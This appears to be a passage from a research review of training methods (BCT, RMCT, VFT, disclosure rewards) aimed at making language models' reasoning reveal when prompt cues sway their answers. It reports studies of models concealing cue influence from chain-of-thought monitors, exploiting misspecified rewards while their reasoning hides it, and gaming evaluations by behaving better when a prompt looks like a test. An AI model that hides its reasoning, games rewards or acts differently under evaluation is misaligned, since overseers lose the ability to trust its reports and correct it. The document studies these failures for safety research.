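Even a clear mention doesn't guarantee that a monitor will detect the problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should measure separately whether reasoning reflects a model's computation and whether a monitor can use it. They gave a panel of three language models some code, another model's analysis of the code's security flaws, and the reference answer. Although the panel had all the information it needed, it graded only 42% of one model's analyses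 accurately, while marking every analysis as correct would have been accurate 53% of the time. Across three analysed models, the panel marked only 4 of 34 wrong analyses as wrong.

Even when a monitor succeeds, the reasoning may not have helped it. In a second study, Li and colleagues added hints from supposed authorities to factual questions. In a small set of cases, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but a rule that looked only at the final answers did equally well. A verbalization rate records what a response contains, but not whether a monitor benefits from it. Running the same monitor on responses from the original and BCT models, without telling it which cues to look for, would measure more directly how much oversight is lost.

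Checking whether a response acknowledges a cue also detects only one of the three ways that Davies and Bearman say reasoning can misrepresent a model's computation. It can detect a plausible justification for an answer the model had already settled on. But the reasoning may also help the model compute something that its words do not describe, or carry hidden information in its exact wording. To detect these two problems, researchers have to alter or reword the reasoning and see whether performance changes. A BCT model that mentioned every influential cue could still fail those tests.

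### How much unmentioned influence remains

The verbalization rate describes only the cases where a cue changed the answer. A developer may care more about how often a cue changes the answer without any mention, out of all responses. If i is the rate of influence and v the verbalization rate among influenced responses, this is

$$\text{unmentioned influence}=i\,(1-v)$$

If BCT reduces v to zero, unmentioned influence falls only if i falls by a larger proportion than the original v. For a model that mentioned 60% of influential cues, BCT would have to remove more than 60% of the influence, compared with more than 8% for a model that mentioned 8%. BCT is therefore riskier for models whose reasoning was more informative before training.

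Turpin and colleagues measured this quantity before and after a further stage of reinforcement learning, which included a cue in 90% of the prompts and rewarded the model for giving the cued wrong answer. They compared an untreated model, a BCT model and a model trained with verbalization fine-tuning (VFT). To prepare the VFT data, they found responses in which a cue had changed the answer but the model hadn't mentioned it, then had Claude 4 Sonnet edit the model's clean reasoning to acknowledge the cue and give the cued answer. The table shows averages over cues that appeared in the reinforcement learning but not in the BCT or VFT training.

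| Model | Stage | Influence | Verbalization | Unmentioned influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | Before reinforcement learning | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| BCT | Before reinforcement learning | 2.5% | 4% | 2.5% |
| VFT | Before reinforcement learning | Slightly above 10% | 43% | 6% |
| Untreated | After reinforcement learning | Over 99% | 11% | 88% |
| BCT | After reinforcement learning | Over 99% | 1% | 99% |
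| VFT | After reinforcement learning | Over 99% | 94% | 6% |

Before reinforcement learning, the BCT model was the least likely of the three to be influenced by a cue without mentioning it. Although it mentioned cues less often, they affected few of its answers. A developer who stopped at that point would have good reason to prefer BCT.

Reinforcement learning then restored the influence but not the mentions. For three of the five cues, the BCT model's verbalization rate fell to zero. Even a low rate can be useful in practice, because a single clear mention can alert a developer to a pattern that affects many other responses. Someone who read 50 influenced responses would almost certainly find a mention at a rate of 11%, would find one about 40% of the time at a rate of 1%, and would never find one at a rate of zero.

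The danger is smaller in practice than in this experiment, since few developers would reward cued wrong answers on nine out of ten prompts. Unmentioned influence reached 88% even in the untreated model, so BCT added only 11 points. In another run, Turpin and colleagues left three of the cues out of the reinforcement learning. Influence from those cues still rose, and unmentioned influence reached 66% with BCT, 63% in the untreated model and 15% with VFT.

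VFT has its own drawback, because it slightly increased the influence of cues. Turpin and colleagues also warn that when a model can carry out exploits only by reasoning about them, teaching it to discuss exploits might lead it to ones it would not otherwise have found. Before reinforcement learning, the VFT model correctly omitted the cue in 97% of the cases where an unseen cue had not changed its answer.

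## Rewarding equal outcomes instead of identical responses

BCT suppresses mentions of a cue because it trains the model on a complete response that never refers to one. RMCT, which Imran and colleagues propose instead, compares only how often a chosen outcome occurs with and without the cue. The model can discuss the cue, reject it or not mention it without changing its reward, as long as the outcome stays the same.

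### How the reward works

For each question, training repeats these steps:

1. Sample N responses to the cued prompt and N to the clean prompt from the current model.
2. Set T to 1 for each response that shows the chosen outcome and to 0 for the others. In the sycophancy experiments, the outcome is a final answer that matches the cued option.
3. Compute p_x, the share of responses to the cued prompt with T = 1, and p_ref, the same share for the clean prompt.
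4. Give each response to the cued prompt the reward below.
5. Update the model so that responses with positive rewards become more likely and those with negative rewards less likely.

$$r=-(p_x-p_{\text{ref}})\,(T-p_x)$$

Imran and colleagues imagine a model that picks the cued option in 40% of responses with the cue and 5% without it, a gap of 0.35. A response that follows the cue gets −0.35 × (1 − 0.4) = −0.21, and any other response gets −0.35 × (0 − 0.4) = +0.14.

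If the cued rate falls below the reference rate, the signs reverse. A model that picks the cued option 2% of the time with the cue and 5% without it earns about +0.03 for picking that option. RMCT therefore doesn't teach a model to avoid whatever the user suggests, which Wang and colleagues' model learned to do when every training cue was wrong.

The formula comes from the squared gap between the two rates. With the reference rate held fixed,

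$$-\nabla_\theta\,\tfrac12(p_x-p_{\text{ref}})^2=\mathbb{E}_y\big[-(p_x-p_{\text{ref}})(T-p_x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

and the factor in front of the log-probability is the reward. Training estimates p_x from the same responses that it rewards, which adds a bias of order 1/N. This is small for the 128 responses per prompt that the researchers used.

They also normalize the rewards within each question's group of responses. If they divide by the standard deviation, as is usual, the size of the gap between the rates cancels out, because the standard deviation is proportional to it. The update would then depend on which rate is higher but not on how far apart they are, so chance differences between nearly equal rates would affect the model as strongly as real differences, though in random directions.

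### Results on Llama and GPT-OSS

Imran and colleagues tested RMCT alongside BCT in their experiments on concealment, with the same two models and six cues. The table summarizes the statistically significant changes from the original models.

| Measure | BCT | RMCT |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to the cued answer, training cue | Fell in both models, by more than with RMCT | Fell in both models |
| Switching to the cued answer, average of unseen cues | Fell in Llama only | Fell in both models |
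| Mentions of the cue when the answer switched, training cue | Fell in both models | Fell in GPT-OSS only |
| Mentions of the cue when the answer switched, unseen cues | Average fell in both models | No fall for any cue; average rose in GPT-OSS |

The main difference in switching comes from the planted earlier answer, which GPT-OSS followed more often after BCT but less often after RMCT. BCT worked better on the training cue, so its advantage is on cues the developer can anticipate.

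A fall in mentions that is not statistically significant could still be real. When the researchers trained on two kinds of cue instead of one, RMCT did reduce mentions of the cues, though much less than BCT did. The results therefore support the claim that RMCT causes less concealment than BCT more strongly than the claim that it causes none.

RMCT also transferred best to unseen cues in the comparison by Gupta and colleagues, even if Gemma's letter preference inflated its lead. Gupta also co-wrote the RMCT paper, so this confirmation is not fully independent.

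RMCT needs fewer questions than BCT but more computation. Imran and colleagues used 64 questions and sampled 128 responses to each of two prompts per question, or 16,384 responses in total. BCT used 4,096 training examples, so by this count RMCT took about four times the compute. In tuning runs, BCT needed at least 2,000 questions to reduce switching significantly, while RMCT needed only 64.

Multiple-choice questions are plentiful, so the extra compute probably matters more here than the saving in data. Needing less data could matter more for AI agents, because developers may have to build each scenario by hand, but sampling 256 long attempts per scenario would also take a lot of compute.

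### Equal rates that are equally bad

Two rates can match at any level. If a model gives harmful advice in 40% of its responses to both prompts, the gap is zero, so every reward is zero and training leaves the harm in place. This method therefore also needs the audits that Africa and Mani recommend for consistency training.

The reference rate can also change during training, and responses to the clean prompt earn no reward of their own that would keep it stable. A penalty for moving away from the original model limits this drift, but it applies to the whole response rather than to the outcome specifically.

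Imran and colleagues describe an optional anchor reward for the clean prompt:

$$r_{\text{anchor}}=-(p_x-p_x^{(0)})\,(T-p_x)$$

Here p_x is the current rate on the clean prompt and p_x⁽⁰⁾ is the rate before training. Suppose the rate has drifted from 5% to 25%. A response to the clean prompt then earns −0.20 × 0.75 = −0.15 if it has the outcome and +0.05 if it doesn't, so training pulls the rate back down. The anchor reward is weighted by α and the consistency reward by 1 − α.

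None of their experiments used the anchor. They chose each cued option at random from the wrong answers, and nothing in the clean prompt distinguished it from the others. They reasoned that the reference rate could drift only if the model's clean answers changed overall, for example through a change in accuracy. Accuracy on clean prompts went from 13% to 18% in Llama and from 11% to 10% in GPT-OSS, but both changes were within the margin of error. Gemma's letter preference is such an overall change, so the reasoning does not hold for every model.

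The anchor preserves the original rate even when that rate is bad. If harmful advice on clean prompts fell from 40% to 10%, a harmful response would earn 0.30 × 0.90 = +0.27, and training would push the rate back up toward 40%. A developer could replace the original rate with a lower one, but that would be ordinary safety training, because the developer would have to know which outcome is bad and how rare it should be.

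RMCT can also use several reference prompts and train toward their average rate or their lowest rate. Using the lowest rate biases the target downward. If four prompts all have a true rate of 10%, the lowest of four estimates from 128 responses each will average about 7%. Training would then keep lowering the rate even though the prompts already agreed. That may be welcome when the outcome is harmful advice, but not when it is refusing a request, which is sometimes right.

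Measuring a single yes-or-no outcome misses other changes. Suppose a cue for B makes a model change its answer from A to D while the rate of B stays at 5%. The reward is zero despite the changed answer. Imran and colleagues outline, but did not test, an extension that computes the reward separately for each possible outcome and adds the results. This would penalize the change from A to D.

### How outcome rewards can change the reasoning

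RMCT's reward does not depend on the chain of thought, but it can still change what the model writes there when responses that follow the cue mention it more often than responses that don't.

Suppose that 40 of 100 responses to a cued prompt follow the cue and receive the earlier reward of −0.21, while the other 60 receive +0.14. The cue is mentioned in 30 of the 40 responses that follow it and 15 of the 60 that don't. The average reward is then −0.09 for the 45 responses that mention the cue and +0.08 for the 55 that don't, so training will tend to make phrases such as "the user thinks" less likely. If the model mentioned the cue equally often in both groups, the average reward for a mention would be zero.

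This pressure reduces mentions of the cue overall, and the verbalization rate falls if the model also mentions the cue less often in responses that still follow it. Imran and colleagues warn about this kind of correlation. It could explain why the rate fell on GPT-OSS's training cue, but they did not test this.

Drori and colleagues (2025) describe two ways in which training on outputs alone can make a model's reasoning look safer than it is. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may carry that style into its reasoning. The model also writes its reasoning before its output, and safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output reinforces that reasoning too.

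In a more extreme case, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models with flawed rewards that depended only on the final output (*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*). In one task, the prompt set a word limit but the reward favoured exceeding it. In another, the models compared two responses that people liked equally, and the reward favoured picking the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, the reward favoured code that passed some tests and failed others. Control models received a reward that matched the instructions.

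The models exploited the flawed rewards in 87% of their outputs, while the control models met the same criteria in 5%. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the exploits. In the word-limit task, a model could reason about staying within the limit and then write three times as many words. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

RMCT should be less prone to this, because its reward discourages the unwanted outcome and the cue is in the prompt, where the model can refer to it. The models in these experiments had no such text in their prompts. But their reasoning became uninformative even though the reward did not penalize its content, so leaving the chain of thought out of the reward is not enough to keep it useful.

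### Rewarding a model for admitting a cue's influence

A developer can also train for disclosure directly. Imran and colleagues suggest adding a reward for mentioning the cue to the RMCT reward, but did not try it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) later tested a reward that depends on a language model's judgments of whether the final answer shows the behaviour that the added text encourages, and whether the reasoning gives that text as a reason for it.

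The table compares these rewards for five kinds of response. The first two columns of figures assume rates of 40% and 5%, and the 0.1 bonus is invented. Only differences within a column matter.

| Response to the cued prompt | RMCT | RMCT with 0.1 for mentioning the cue | Reward of Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the cue and says so | −0.21 | −0.11 | +4 |
| Follows the cue silently | −0.21 | −0.21 | −2 |
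| Mentions the cue and rejects it | +0.14 | +0.24 | 0 |
| Ignores the cue silently | +0.14 | +0.14 | 0 |
| Claims to follow the cue but gives another answer | +0.14 | +0.24 | −2 |

The simple bonus keeps the incentive to resist the cue, but it also rewards false claims. The bonus gains relative weight as training succeeds. Once the rates have converged to 7% and 5%, following the cue lowers the reward by only about 0.02, so the bonus of 0.1 dominates.

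Fu and colleagues penalize both undisclosed influence from the cue and claims that conflict with the answer. However, following the cue openly earns 4 points more than resisting it, so when a group contains both kinds of response, training favours the one that follows the cue. On some of their prompts, which encourage deception, a deceptive answer that is openly explained earns more than an honest one. This reward would conflict with RMCT if the two were combined. The reward also cannot detect a false claim when the model would have given the same answer without the cue, so such a claim earns the full 4 points.

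They trained three open models with 4 to 24 billion parameters, using this reward and two self-distillation methods. In those methods, a frozen copy of the model receives extra instructions on how to describe the added text's role, including when it had no effect. The trained model learns from that copy without seeing the instructions.

To measure the results, they estimated how many of the answers caused by a cue a monitor detects. Nobody can observe this share directly, because some answers would have matched the cue anyway. Let p₁ and p₀ be the rates of the cued answer with and without the cue. At least a share R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ of the cued answers must be due to the cue. If the monitor flags a share t of all cued answers, the detection rate r_c for those caused by the cue satisfies

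$$\max\!\Big(0,\frac{t+R-1}{R}\Big)\le r_c\le\min\!\Big(1,\frac{t}{R}\Big)$$

For example, if the rates are 50% and 20%, R is 0.6. A monitor that flags 70% of the cued answers could be detecting anywhere from 50% to 100% of those the cue caused. It may also flag answers that would have been the same without the cue, or it may have no false alarms.

Fu and colleagues multiplied each bound by the share of other answers that the monitor correctly left unflagged. On a scale of 0 to 100, the upper-bound score improved in all 27 combinations of model, training method and monitor, and the lower-bound score improved in 26. For Mistral Small 3.2 trained with the reward, one monitor's upper-bound score rose from 45.8 to 76.3 and its lower-bound score from 36.6 to 61.6, while several gains for Qwen3.5-9B were below one point. Scores on some individual tasks fell substantially, and each result comes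 from a single training seed.

One test prompt asked how to market a privacy-friendly VPN app that secretly collects user data, and warned that failing to advertise privacy could hurt the manager's chance of promotion. The original Qwen3.5-9B reasoned that it must refuse to deceive users, but then recommended advertising privacy and security. After training with any of the three methods, the model still gave a deceptive recommendation, but its reasoning connected the recommendation to the pressure for downloads or promotion. Three monitors each judged the reasoning four times. They detected the influence of this pressure in all 12 judgments for each trained version, compared with 1 of 12 for the original.

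Fu and colleagues do not claim that the reasoning became more faithful. They also did not test models that were told to hide an influence or evade a monitor.

### When admission becomes a habit

An admission is informative only if the model makes it more often when the cue has changed its answer. Turpin and colleagues checked this for VFT, their method of fine-tuning a model on reasoning edited to acknowledge a cue. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influenced answers where the model admits the influence and the share of uninfluenced answers where it doesn't claim any. A model scores 50% if it always admits influence or never does.

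On cues absent from the VFT data, balanced accuracy was 68% before reinforcement learning, peaked at 77% during it, and then fell to 57% as the model began admitting influence almost every time. If the model was by then admitting 94% of real influence, as it did at the end, a score of 57% means it also claimed influence in about 80% of the cases where the cue had made no difference.

Hardly any such cases remained, because reinforcement learning had made the cues change nearly every answer. Turpin and colleagues point out that always admitting influence is the best policy in that setting. The same habit would have little value in ordinary use. If a cue changed 100 of 1,000 answers, a model with these rates would make 94 true admissions and 720 false ones, so only about 12% of its admissions would be true.

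The admissions also became vaguer. Before reinforcement learning, most of them named both the cued answer and the answer the reasoning supported. Afterwards, the model mostly noted only that it had a hint. A monitor could still flag the response, but a reader could no longer tell what the model would have answered without the hint. The VFT model sometimes wrote similar phrases even on prompts with no cue. Turpin and colleagues suspect that training on a more realistic mixture of influenced and uninfluenced answers would prevent the constant admissions, but did not test this.

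VFT requires examples of known cues. Yan and Hewitt don't need them because they infer what a flawed reward favours. They save outputs and their rewards during a first training run, ask a language model for eight descriptions of the reward, and keep the one that most improves an untrained model's reward when added to its prompt. They then restart training from the beginning and show the model this description in half of the attempts. The update treats those responses as if the model had seen only the ordinary prompt, so the model learns to mention the rewarded behaviour without being shown the description.

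This raised the share of misaligned models' responses that the monitor flagged from 18% to 85%, but the models still exploited the reward in 79% of outputs. The monitor also flagged more responses from the control models, which had learned the intended behaviour. These false alarms were worst when the models compared two equally good responses. The correct reward in that task favoured a near tie, and the inferred description added that this held "regardless of response quality". Reasoning that repeated such a rule looked suspicious even though the model was behaving as intended.

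A model that acknowledges cues more often is not necessarily better at resisting them. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) reports that vision-language models, which process images and text, can acknowledge cues more often while also making more errors that favor the cued answer. It recommends measuring correctness, cue following and acknowledgment on the same examples.

### Making test behaviour match deployment behaviour

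A prompt can also reveal that it is part of a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that if a model recognizes an evaluation and acts on that knowledge, the results may no longer indicate how it behaves in deployment. Researchers call this behaviour "evaluation gaming". One response is to make tests more realistic, but this becomes harder as models learn to notice subtler signs of a test.

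Imran and colleagues propose training the model to behave the same way whether or not a prompt looks like a test. They think RMCT suits this better than BCT for two reasons. First, the signs of a test are often spread throughout a prompt, so a clean copy may not exist, but RMCT can compare prompts that differ in many ways. Second, BCT could train the model to stop saying that it suspects a test, and those statements are one of the best signs developers have of evaluation gaming.

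Consistency training should use behaviour on deployment-like prompts as the reference. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 2% of test-like runs and 20% of deployment-like runs. Using deployment-like behaviour as the reference moves the test-like rate toward 20%, and the tests then reveal the problem. Using test-like behaviour would instead pull the deployment-like rate down to 2%, but the test result would be 2% before and after training, so it could not show whether behaviour in real use had improved.

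This means rewarding misbehaviour in tests. With these rates, a test-like run with the shortcut earns 0.18 × 0.98, or about +0.18. The aim is to measure the fault, so ordinary safety training would have to reduce it afterwards. The researchers are unsure how well the two kinds of training would combine.

The formula also gives zero reward to every response if none of the test-like responses shows the behaviour, because p_x is then 0 and T is 0 for every response. A sample of 128 responses would contain no shortcuts about 8% of the time at a true rate of 2%, and about 53% of the time at 0.5%. A model that never misbehaved in tests would therefore give RMCT nothing to reinforce, although it would be the most successful at evaluation gaming. Pulling both rates toward their average would not help, because only the deployment-like responses would then earn nonzero rewards, and their rate would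 fall instead.

For now, Imran and colleagues would keep the consistency-trained model as a separate copy and not deploy it. Developers could run the copy and the original on the same evaluation. If the original took the shortcut in 2% of runs and the copy in 15%, the gap would suggest that the original had been responding to signs of a test. It would not prove this, since consistency training can change other behaviour too. To see how much of the gap comes from the training itself, developers could test a second copy trained on pairs of identical prompts, as in Imran and colleagues' control experiments.

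They are cautious about deployment because of what caused the fault. Some pressure in training made the model behave better in tests, and a consistency reward opposes that pressure without removing it. The model might satisfy both the pressure and the reward by being consistent only on prompts where developers train or check for consistency. For example, it could take the shortcut in 2% of test-like runs, 2% of runs that developers built to resemble deployment, and 20% of real deployment runs. The reward would be zero, and comparing the two constructed sets would reveal no problem. No experiment has tested whether this happens.

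Reference prompts from real use would make such a split harder for the model. The AI Security Institute's case study draws on records of its own staff using Claude Code, a coding agent. These records make it possible to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If the task itself makes a model suspect a test, it will also do so when a real user sets it, and the test remains fairly representative. So consistency training would need to address the suspicion caused by the environment, by pairing the same task in a simulated setting and a real one.
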